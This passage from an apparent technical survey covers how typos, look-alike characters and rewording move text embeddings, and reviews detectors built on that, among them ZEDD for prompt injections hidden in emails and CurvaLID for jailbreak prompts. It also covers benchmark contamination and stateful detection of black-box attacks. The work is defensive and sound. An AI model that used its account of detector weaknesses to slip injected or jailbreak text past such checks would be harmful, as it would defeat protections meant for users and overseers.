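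Prompts with the same format and topic can still differ in difficulty. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) gives the example of two questions about Python, one about a piece of syntax and the other about why functions running at the same time interfere with one another. Its router first uses a separate model to judge what a prompt requires, including how much reasoning and exactness, and records the probabilities of those judgements. Routing with these probabilities gave an accuracy of 72.64%, compared with 69.23% for the best single model, and did better on average than dense embeddings and TF-IDF. The probabilities also make it easier to see why the router chose a model, but the judging step adds time.

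### Checks before use

A developer can test for locality with records the router already needs. The test compares the models' scores on each prompt with their scores on its nearest neighbours, then with their scores on random prompts of the same topic. If the neighbours' scores are hardly more similar than the random prompts' scores, as on RouterBench, a lookup table by topic will probably do as well as kNN. Li recommends calculating the correlation between distance and agreement, but the developer should do this for individual pairs as well as for bins.

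The router also needs a test on unfamiliar tasks. This means removing every prompt of one task from the store, routing those prompts, and repeating this for each task. A random split isn't enough, because it leaves similar prompts on both sides. The results should include two simple alternatives: always using the best single model, and choosing randomly between two good models at the same total cost. Reporting the results at each cost penalty separately is also useful. In Torti and colleagues' tests on RouterBench, hidden states improved kNN at nine of the 13 penalties, which the average doesn't show.

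While the router is running, the distance to the k-th neighbour shows whether the store contains enough similar prompts. Li suggests caution when this distance is unusually large compared with distances in the training data. The developer could set a limit that 99% of familiar prompts meet and send any prompt that exceeds it to the best single model. But a small distance doesn't guarantee a good prediction, because a prompt can share its neighbours' topic but need a different kind of answer.

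Disagreement among the neighbours is another warning sign. In the example about dates, the large model's score minus the small model's was 0, 1, 0, −1 and 1 on the five neighbours. The average is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.37, so the large model's advantage could easily be chance. With 100 neighbours in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.075, and the advantage would be convincing. That helps explain why Li's results improved with more neighbours, although a larger neighbourhood also includes less similar prompts. Agreement can also mislead, because if most of the neighbours come from one unsuitable task, the same model may score higher on all of them and still be wrong for the query.

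## Detecting small input changes that move the embedding far

Misspellings barely affected the routers in the previous section, but they can cause serious trouble for a system that searches by vector. Typing "lock the fornt door" changes the raw input only slightly, but if the vector moves far, the search may miss the stored prompt "lock the front door" or return an unrelated one. The developer needs to know how far such changes move a given encoder's vectors, and whether a program can detect the changes as prompts arrive.

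### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

A tokenizer can split a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces, as with "fornt" earlier. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) compared how several tokenizers split "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro".

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro |
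| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

With GPT-2's tokenizer, mistyping "doctor" as "doctro" replaces the token "doctor" with "doct" and "ro", which also occurs in words unrelated to medicine. Attention can combine the pieces, and a model trained on many examples of the misspelling may still recognise the word, but its input vectors are completely different. ByT5 treats every byte as a token, so the first four of the word's six tokens stay the same.

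A tokenizer built from unedited web pages may give a common misspelling such as "teh" its own token. The model can then learn what "teh" means from context, as it does for any other word.

Look-alike characters cause a similar problem because computers store each character as a number. The Latin letter "o" is number 111, while the almost identical Cyrillic letter is 1086. A pasted word that contains the Cyrillic letter looks normal on the screen, but the tokenizer can't match it to the usual token.

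A typing error can cause wrong answers even when it doesn't split a word into several tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of their 14 models gave the wrong answer. Each word has its own token, but the error produced a real word with a different meaning.

### The effect on language models

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same design, starting values and training settings but different tokenizers. Native speakers of five languages then altered simple multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the capital of France. The relative drop in accuracy is:

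drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on originals

If a model answers 95% of the original questions correctly and the drop is 0.15, it answers about 81% of the altered ones correctly.

| Change | Average drop across 14 models |
|---|---|
| Look-alike characters, English | 0.11 |
| Typing errors, English | 0.15 |
| Missing spaces, English | 0.17 |
| Typing errors, Italian | 0.23 |
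| Regional dialects, Farsi | 0.30 |
| Styled characters, such as circled letters, English | 0.53 |

Splitting text into bytes didn't always help. For English typing errors, ByT5's drop was 0.17, while Llama 3.2, whose tokenizer breaks "doctro" into three pieces, still had a smaller drop of 0.08. For Turkish typing errors, ByT5's drop was smaller, at 0.11 compared with 0.22. The questions came from only 40 originals in each language, so some of these differences may be due to chance. ByT5 also needs 4.4 tokens per English word, which makes processing slower.

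Larger models weren't much more robust. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 for one with 7 billion.

These figures measure wrong answers, not how far the vectors moved. A vector can move far without changing the answer to an easy question, so a developer who uses the vectors for search has to measure the movement directly.

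### How far a typing error moves a hidden state

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, tested the effect of small input changes with 110 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed by one replaced letter or two swapped letters in a single word, such as "capitla" for "capital". Shravan ran them through two small models with GPT-2's design and compared the hidden states of the last token.

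One model learned its token vectors in the usual way. The other calculated each token's vector from its bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spellings had similar vectors from the start.

| Measure | Learned token vectors | Byte-level token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between correct and misspelled prompts | 0.857 | 0.879 |
| Prompts that kept the same most likely next token | 47.3% | 55.5% |

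For vectors of length 1, these cosines correspond to distances of about 0.53 and 0.49, so the embedding moved roughly 8% less with the byte-level vectors. The difference in the second row is nine prompts out of 110.

The gain may be small because both models used the GPT-2 tokenizer, which could still split a mistyped word into different tokens before the byte-level vectors had any effect. Shravan also tested only one training run of each model, so part of the difference may be chance. Whether 0.857 counts as close depends on the usual cosine between unrelated prompts in the same model.

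Byte-level vectors also bring some unrelated words closer together. Shravan's examples are "compute" and "commute", and "nation" and "notion", which the model's later layers then have to separate.

### Reading text as pixels

Another approach is to give the network pictures of the characters. *PIXEL-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that listens for a keyword the user has typed. It draws each character as a 16×16-pixel grey image, and a small network turns each image into a vector. The mean cosine between look-alike characters and the Latin letters they resemble was 0.785, compared with −0.002 between different Latin letters.

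To test whole keywords, Arigala and colleagues replaced every letter that had a look-alike in their list, which changed 67% of the characters. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. On the harder of two test sets, it rose by 11.2 percentage points, from 9.57% to 20.81%. For an otherwise identical model that looked up a learned vector for each character, it rose by 31.3 points, from 9.55% to 40.85%. The two models were equally accurate on normal text, so the added robustness didn't reduce accuracy.

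Pixels helped less when digits replaced letters, as in "cl0sed", probably because a digit only roughly resembles a letter. The error rate rose by 22.1 points with pixels and 26.5 points without them. Placing "0" near "O" because they look alike helps with disguised words but could make two different part numbers hard to tell apart.

In *Pixel-TTS*, Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a program that reads text aloud. They trained it on English and tested it on German sentences containing 62 characters it had never seen. Its word error rate was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for a character-based version. Visual similarity helped, but neither version was usable in German without further training.

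### Search with misspelled queries

Typing errors damage some search encoders much more than others. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, changed one word in each query by adding, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. They measured the relative loss in nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The table shows the losses on the MS MARCO search dataset.

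| Encoder | Loss from one misspelled word per query |
|---|---|
| Contriever, an older BERT-style encoder | about 42% |
| DIVER and ReasonEmbed, trained for queries that need reasoning | about 27% |
| BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder | about 17% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, Linq and GTE, built on language models | 6% to 12% |

The most robust encoders started from language models trained on huge amounts of messy web text. Li and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for their robustness but haven't proved it. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two encoders trained for reasoning also started from language models but were not among the most robust.

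Query length probably matters too. MS MARCO queries average six words, so one typo damages a sixth of a typical query. Contriever's loss was only 24% on another dataset, where queries average about nine words.

Replacing a word with a synonym caused larger losses than a typing error in most of the encoders, at 22% to 27% on MS MARCO. The losses partly reflect damaged sentences, because some of the automatic replacements were poor. For example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" became "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

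Li and colleagues also looked for ways to predict which encoders would be fragile. The clearest warning sign was that an encoder's vectors lay in a narrow cone. But training encoders to spread out their vectors didn't reliably make them more robust, so the narrow cone may be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

Search errors can also affect the answers users receive. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested a question-answering system that used Contriever to find documents and Llama 3.1 8B to answer. In one configuration, spelling errors lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 27.6% to 17.6% on SQuAD. The language model also read the misspelled questions, so search errors may not account for the whole loss.

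Matching short runs of letters can find misspelled names that a vector search misses. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) combines the two methods to match names in different datasets. "Montgomery" and the misspelling "Montegomery" share six of their 11 distinct three-letter runs, so they match easily. "OKC" and "Oklahoma City" share none, but their vectors are close together.

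The combined search took 30 candidates from each method. Taking 60 candidates from the vector search alone worked as well on average, but accuracy was about one percentage point lower on place names without a country or region. Letter matching is weak on short words. For example, "front" and "fornt" share no three-letter sequence, even though they differ by one swap.

### The image precedent

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found an extreme form of this problem in image encoders several years earlier. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, they took two unrelated pictures and altered the pixels of the first until its vector, taken from the next-to-last layer of an image classifier, nearly matched the second's. To a person, the altered picture still looked like the first.

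The alteration barely changed the picture's pixels but moved its embedding far from the original, to almost the same vector as an unrelated picture that looked completely different. The two pictures therefore formed a near-collision. A search using the altered picture would have returned images similar to the unrelated one.

Engstrom and colleagues then tested networks that had undergone robust training. Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Robust training instead minimises:

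average over images of [largest loss for any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Each training step first looks for a small pixel change that makes the network perform badly. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. The limit ε sets how large the change can be.

With robust networks, Engstrom and colleagues couldn't bring the first picture's vector close to the second's without allowing changes much larger than ε. When they removed the limit, the altered picture came to resemble the second one. Closeness between vectors was therefore better evidence that two pictures looked alike. The robust networks were slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

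Robust training is harder to apply to text than to images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but the smallest edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character. Small edits can also reverse a request, so an encoder trained to ignore every one-word change would treat "lock" and "unlock" as the same. A developer would have to train it to ignore only edits that preserve meaning.

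### Correcting the text and measuring the shift

The simplest detector compares a prompt with a corrected version of itself:

1. Convert special characters to their ordinary forms.
2. Run a spelling corrector.
3. Encode the original and the corrected text with the same settings.
4. Calculate shift = 1 − cos(E(original), E(corrected)), where E(·) is the vector, and flag the prompt if the shift passes a threshold.

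The illustrative cosine between "lock the fornt door" and the correct version was 0.78, so the shift (1 minus the cosine) is 0.22. An extra comma typically gives a shift of about 0.02. The detector therefore flags errors that move the embedding far and ignores those that barely move it. Dividing the shift by the number of edits gives a ratio similar to the one used for the Lipschitz constants, but for a single pair of prompts.

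This method needs only a corrector and one extra encoding. The corrector's output serves as the clean reference, so the result is only as reliable as the correction.

For the first step, developers often use NFKC, a Unicode standard that converts characters such as circled and full-width letters into plain ones. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the XGLM tokenizer applied NFKC automatically. On six kinds of styled text that NFKC can undo, XGLM's average drop in accuracy was 0.09, compared with 0.59 across all 14 tokenizers. On upside-down text, which NFKC can't undo, XGLM's drop was 0.87. NFKC also doesn't convert Cyrillic letters into the Latin letters they resemble, so those need a separate conversion table.

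Converting a prompt to NFKC can change its meaning. For example, "10²" becomes "102" because NFKC replaces the superscript 2 with an ordinary one. A program that also needs the user's exact text should keep the original.

Spelling correction has similar problems. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that a word can have more than one standard form, such as "labor" and "labour", and that correction can remove features of a dialect. A corrector may also change a surname or product code that it doesn't recognise. It may miss "weak" in place of "week", because both are correctly spelled. It also won't detect the change from "lock" to "unlock", because there is nothing to correct and so the shift is 0.

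A safer option is to search with the vectors for both the original and corrected text and combine the results. A wrong correction then adds poor candidates but doesn't hide the results for the original text. A semantic cache would still need to check those candidates before reusing an answer.

### Comparing a prompt with a clean reference

Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection, or ZEDD, looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or document to make a language model do something the user didn't ask for. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, compare each suspicious text x′ with a clean version x:

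drift(x, x′) = 1 − cos(E(x), E(x′))

They first trained four encoders on pairs of texts to place two clean versions close together and to separate an injected text from its clean version. The method therefore needs training data, despite the name "zero-shot". To set the threshold, they fitted a bell curve to the drift scores for each of the two kinds of pair. They aimed to flag about half of all pairs, with at most 3% false alarms.

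The test used 51,603 pairs based on emails from a public prompt-injection challenge. Half of the pairs contained injected text. The last column of the table shows the false-alarm rate, calculated from the reported accuracy, the detection rate and this even split.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Injections detected | False alarms, reported | False alarms, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (Sentence-BERT) | 90.75% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
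| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The reported rates don't match the implied rates for any of the encoders. The method clearly separated most of the test pairs, but the exact false-alarm rates aren't reliable.

The larger problem is finding a clean reference. Sekar and colleagues produced theirs by asking GPT-3.5 to rewrite each injected email without the attack. A deployed system has only the email it receives. It could use a language model to rewrite every email, but this would add a model call and expose the rewriting model to the hidden instructions. A clean reference is easier to find when a program sends text that should match an approved template, because the developer can store the template's vector in advance.

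The test also provides little evidence about small edits. The emails averaged about 1,750 characters, and in one published example the clean version reduces several paragraphs to a single line. Some clean versions still contained a request for the assistant to send the email that the attacker wanted, so the labels may be unreliable.

### Masking words and measuring instability

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, or GPS, doesn't need a clean reference. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, test how much a text's vector changes when they hide individual words. They expect texts altered to fool a classifier to be less stable than ordinary ones. The detector works in five steps:

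1. Average the final hidden states of the text's tokens to get its vector, e.
2. Rank the words by how strongly a small change in each one's token vectors would affect the classifier's loss.
3. Replace one of the 20 highest-ranked words with a mask token, encode the text again to get ẽ, and calculate sensitivity = 1 − cos(e, ẽ).
4. Restore the word and repeat the test with the next one.
5. Give the sensitivities and importance scores, in the order of the words, to a small neural network that decides whether the text has been altered.

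Tuck and Verma tested two classifiers on film reviews, business reviews and news articles, using three methods of altering text. Mean sensitivity was 0.014 for ordinary texts and 0.028 for altered ones. Masking randomly chosen words gave almost the same means, 0.013 and 0.026, so the whole altered text seems less stable, not just the changed words.

The choice of words still mattered for detection. On film reviews altered word by word with the TextFooler method, one classifier's detector was 85.9% accurate with ranked words and 73.1% with random ones. Across all 18 combinations of classifier, dataset and method, the average accuracy with ranked words was 88.5%:

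| Type of alteration | Average detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changed letters (DeepWordBug) | 92.9% |
| Substituted words (TextFooler) | 89.4% |
| Substituted words chosen to fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 83.2% |

The detector usually worked on new datasets, but not always on new kinds of alteration. After training on inputs with changed letters, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on inputs altered the same way, but only 0.649 on inputs altered with words chosen to fit the context.

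GPS needs labelled examples of altered texts and access to the classifier's internal calculations, so it won't work with an encoder that a developer can reach only through a company's API. It also has to encode the text once more for each masked word, although masking only five words kept about 98% of the performance.

The test included only alterations that had changed the classifier's decision, so it doesn't show how GPS responds to ordinary typing errors, most of which don't change it. A search system also has no classifier loss for ranking words, so a developer would need to find a substitute or mask words at random.

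### Measuring the local geometry

A detector can also examine how a prompt's neighbours are arranged. CurvaLID (2025) uses a classifier to decide whether a prompt is an attack, based on two such measures. The first is local intrinsic dimension, the intrinsic dimension around a single point. The second is curvature, which measures how sharply the path through the prompt's word vectors turns.

If r₁ to r_k are the distances from a prompt to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, a common estimate of the local intrinsic dimension is:

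LID = −k / [ln(r₁/r_k) + … + ln(r_k/r_k)]

Suppose one prompt has neighbours at distances 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The logarithms add up to −2.37, so the estimate is 4/2.37, or about 1.7. If another prompt's neighbours are at 0.34, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40, the sum is −0.32 and the estimate is about 12.5. The second prompt's neighbours are all almost equally far away, and none is very close. This can happen when a change moves a prompt away from the groups that ordinary prompts form.

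This method needs a large store of ordinary prompts to supply the neighbours and examples of attacks to train the classifier, but it doesn't need a clean version of the incoming prompt. A legitimate question on a new topic can lack close neighbours, so an unusual value isn't proof of tampering. CurvaLID targets prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. These often add much more text than a typing error does, so detecting them wouldn't show that the method can detect a single changed letter.

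### Why most flags can be false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when altered inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are altered, and a detector finds 95% of these but also flags 5% of the normal ones:

altered prompts flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

normal prompts flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The share depends heavily on how common altered prompts are, even though the detector stays the same.

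| Share of prompts that are altered | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Half of the pairs in ZEDD's test contained an injected text, and about 97% of the pairs ZEDD flagged with Mistral were among them. If only 1% of emails contained an injection, about 22% of flags would be correct, assuming the same detection rate and the implied false-alarm rate of 3.4%. ZEDD's target of flagging about half of all pairs would also be unsuitable, because it would mean thousands of false alarms per 10,000 emails.

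If 1% of prompts are altered, the detector in the first example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.96% for half of its flags to be correct. A second check can also help. If it had the detector's original error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 78% of the prompts flagged by both checks would be altered. In practice, an unusual but harmless prompt may well set off both checks, which would lower this figure.

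Detection accuracy also doesn't show where the vectors lie, because a detector can classify inputs well even when altered and clean inputs overlap in the embedding space.

False alarms won't affect all users equally. In the tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, writing Chinese in Latin letters lowered accuracy by 0.60 on average, and adding optional vowel marks to Farsi lowered it by 0.41. Both are ordinary ways of writing, but they change the tokens as much as many deliberate alterations do, so they may move the vectors just as far.

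Suppose 10% of users write in a dialect and the detector wrongly flags 20% of their prompts, compared with 3.3% for everyone else. The overall false-alarm rate is about 5%, but their prompts account for 40% of the false alarms. Developers should therefore measure false alarms separately for each language and dialect, and include prompts with ordinary typing errors among the normal prompts.

They should also choose a response that does little harm when a flag is wrong. Searching again with corrected text takes only a fraction of a second, and a home assistant can ask the user to confirm a command before unlocking a door. Blocking every flagged prompt would mostly hurt people who type badly or write unusually. Stronger action needs more evidence, such as a pattern across many queries from the same user.

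## Detecting inputs that look different but share an embedding

Two inputs can have almost nothing in common as text or pixels and still get nearly the same vector. Sometimes the developer wants this, since a home assistant should treat "secure the main entrance" and "lock the front door" alike even though they share only the word "the". It can also cause errors, for example when two differently worded questions get similar vectors because one manual page answers both, and a cache then gives one user the other's answer.

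### Which differences should disappear

*Robust Encodings* (2020) describes a tradeoff between stability and fidelity. Stability is how often an encoding stays the same when someone alters the input in permitted ways. Fidelity is whether a model given only the encoding can still do its task. An encoder that gave every prompt the same vector would be perfectly stable, but a model given only that vector couldn't tell prompts apart.

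The task determines how much an encoder can discard. In the paper's example, the numbers 2 and 6 can share an encoding if the task is to tell odd numbers from even ones, but not if it is to find the remainder after division by 3, which is 2 for 2 and 0 for 6. Developers of text encoders choose what the encoder can discard when they select training pairs.

Current encoders are still affected by wording even when they shouldn't be. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in existing embedding tests. Average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets, with the largest drops in classification. Among Qwen3 models, increasing the encoder's size from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters made little difference.

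### Excessive invariance

A network is invariant to a change if the change leaves its output the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined the harmful kind. Let F(x) be a network's output for input x, and let o(x) be the correct label, such as the one a person would choose. The pre-image of x contains every input with the same output:

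{x* : F(x*) = F(x)}

A change to x is a nuisance change if the correct label stays the same, and a semantic change if the label changes. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* for which:

F(x*) = F(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

The more familiar kind of adversarial example is the reverse, where the network's decision changes but the correct label doesn't. Different prompts almost never get identical vectors, so a practical test for a prompt encoder is whether two prompts with different meanings have vectors close enough to pass the system's threshold.

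To show how far this failure can go, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that preserves all the information in a picture, so it can also run backwards. It classifies a picture using only 1,000 of its output numbers, one for each category in the ImageNet collection. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

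The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, close to that of standard networks such as VGG19 (28.7%). A similar attack also worked on a common network that can't be run backwards. Injectivity therefore offers little protection if a system uses only part of the output.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Write I(y; z) for the amount of information that z gives about the label y. The information in the picture then splits into two terms:

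I(y; picture) = I(y; used part) + I(y; ignored part, given the used part)

Standard training increases only the first term. Once a few features predict the label well, the network gains little by using others, even if people would consider them essential. Contrastive training without hard negatives probably has the same weakness.

Their remedy is to add a second classifier that predicts the label from the ignored part, and to train the main network to make that classifier fail. They prove that if this training succeeds completely, the used part keeps all the information about the label, provided that later changes to the data meet certain conditions.

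Later work tests invariance with model metamers, which are artificial inputs that produce the same internal values as a real input at a chosen layer. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a 2023 study of more than a dozen image networks. People could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them little better than chance. Training the networks on adversarial examples improved people's accuracy the most, but people still classified the metamers less accurately than the networks did.

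Some of these blind spots are specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adjusted images to match late-layer activations in several networks at once, and the resulting images could look natural and recognisable. Comparing inputs with a second encoder may therefore reveal some false matches from the first, though two encoders with similar training could share a weakness.

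### How reducing sensitivity can increase invariance

Training a network to ignore small changes can make it ignore important ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attribute this to a mismatch between distance and meaning. A distance is aligned with a task if, for every input, all inputs with the same label are closer to it than any input with a different label.

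The number of character edits between two commands doesn't show whether a home assistant should treat them the same way. "Lock the fornt door" and "unlock the front door" are both two edits from "lock the front door", but the first is a typo and the second reverses the command. An encoder trained to ignore up to two edits would fail to distinguish locking from unlocking, while one trained to ignore only one edit could still be sensitive to the typo.

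Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

An experiment on handwritten digits tested the trade-off by changing as little of each image as possible while making people see a different digit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. When changes to a small number of pixels led people to relabel an image, an ordinary network gave the new label 80% of the time. Five networks designed to resist small changes did so only 27% to 58% of the time.

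One network came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it assumed that changes of this size never affect which digit an image shows.

Tramèr and colleagues studied a network's final decisions and note that their argument does not extend to its internal vectors. In image experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, robust training had the opposite effect on internal vectors, making it harder to match those of unrelated pictures. Developers therefore can't assume that making an encoder more robust makes it more or less invariant to changes in meaning, and should test both robustness and invariance.

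The trade-off also appears in text classifiers. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. One attack replaced words with synonyms and succeeded if the model wrongly changed its decision. The other replaced one word with its antonym and succeeded if the model wrongly kept the same decision. The table gives the results for BERT.

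| Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed | Accuracy on normal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| SAFER, which uses random synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| A2T, another form of adversarial training | 21.7% | 56.5% | 84.4% |
| Balanced training on synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym swaps but made antonym swaps more successful. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because A2T made synonym swaps less successful without making antonym swaps more successful. Balanced training made both less successful by pulling the synonym version's vector towards the original's and pushing the antonym version's away. Some antonym swaps don't change the correct answer, so even a perfect model wouldn't score zero on the antonym attack.

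### Three ways to find a reworded test question

If a language model's training data contain the test questions, its score overstates how well it handles new questions. This is called benchmark contamination. Developers try to remove copies before training, but a search for identical text can miss reworded ones.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found a test question in the MATH collection of mathematics problems that also has a version in the training set. The test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" The table compares it with the training version and with an invented question that has a different number.

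| Compared with the test question | Token overlap | Longest shared run of words | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" | 5/13 = 0.38 | 2 | 81, the same |
| "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 13?" | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8 | 69 |

Searching for matching word sequences finds the invented question more easily than the real copy. A common rule requires 13 identical words in a row, so without an exception for short texts, it would miss even an exact copy of this question, which has only nine.

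Embedding search should find both versions, because their topics and structures are so similar. But a high cosine similarity wouldn't show which one has the same answer.

A language model that reads the two questions together can make that distinction if its instructions define what counts as a duplicate. A cache must treat the versions with 11 and 13 as different questions, but someone checking for contamination might count them as duplicates, because learning to solve one teaches the method for the other. Yang and colleagues found pairs like this in a set of school mathematics problems and left open whether they count as contamination.

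### The 2023 experiments on rewording

Yang and colleagues showed that training a model on reworded test questions can greatly inflate its scores. Training Llama 2 13B this way raised its score on the original questions from 54.8 to 85.9 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 28.7 to 95.3 for the school mathematics problems.

They then compared detection methods on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. Their own method used embedding search to find candidates and GPT-4 to judge them. The table gives some of the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

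| Method | Sociology, reworded | US history, reworded | US history, translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical words in a row | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English encoder, threshold 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual encoder, threshold 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search and GPT-4 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The English encoder failed on the translations, so "close in meaning" applies only to the languages an encoder has learned. The score of 0.111 may be an error, because it implies that the multilingual encoder found at most 12 of the 100 English rewordings, even though it found nearly all the Chinese translations.

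A single threshold also worked badly across subjects. At 0.8, embedding search separated the algebra questions well but missed rewordings in sociology. At 0.4, it produced many false matches in algebra. Random pairs are easier to reject than the closest matches in a large collection, so these scores probably overstate how well the methods work in practice.

### Reworded test questions in a modern training set

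In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search on the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They encoded a 1% sample of the data from the main training stage and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. This took two days on eight high-end GPUs.

For each test problem, they took the closest matches from each of five datasets and asked a Gemini model whether each one was a semantic duplicate. They defined duplicates broadly, counting any training example that stated the same task or a more general one, or that supplied the insight needed for the test problem. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the flagged pairs.

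Every problem in MBPP, a basic Python programming test, had at least one duplicate among its top 100 matches in each dataset, as did 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so a search that checked only that match would have missed most of the problems with duplicates.

The share of matches that were duplicates rose from near zero at the lowest similarities examined to 60–85% above a cosine similarity of 0.8. Even in that range, deleting every match would remove many examples that weren't duplicates.

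Standard filters missed nearly all the duplicates. For CodeForces, the best filter removed 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.57%. One of the MBPP filters used a code encoder with a threshold of 0.8 and removed only 0.2%, so comparing vectors instead of words isn't enough by itself to catch these duplicates.

The judge's errors affect how much weight these results can bear. In a check against 190 human labels, the first judge found at least 96% of the equivalent or exact duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was only part of the other. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, a judge that read 100 unrelated pairs would almost certainly flag at least one:

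1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.997

The real rate after the second check must have been lower, because about a quarter of CodeForces problems had no flagged match. Still, the 75.9% could include some problems whose only matches were false. The MBPP result is more reliable, because 40% of the matches sampled from the most similar 0.1% of the data were duplicates, far more than false flags could explain.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether near neighbours that aren't duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to at least 86.0%. Training instead on the closest texts in the corpus, none of which were duplicates, gave 65.3% or 68.6%, depending on the dataset, so similar vectors alone didn't produce the gain.

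The MBPP figures imply about four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples (40% of 0.1%). At this lower rate, duplicates still raised accuracy on the unseen MuSR problems by 10 to 11 percentage points in three models. But MuSR has no known duplicates in the Olmo data, so the rate comes from MBPP, which is a different kind of test. Duplicates of logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic test gave almost no benefit.

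### Noticing many versions of one image

Vectors can also show that a series of queries contains many versions of the same input, which security researchers use to protect image classifiers. An attacker who can see only a classifier's answers may send thousands of slightly different copies of a picture to find one it misclassifies. Each copy may look harmless by itself, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed examining each account's recent queries together.

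Pixel distance is a poor way to compare images, because a small rotation or shift can change nearly every pixel. Take a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels with black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The Euclidean distance between the two images is 255 × √10,000, or 25,500, the largest possible for that image size, although a person would see the same pattern.

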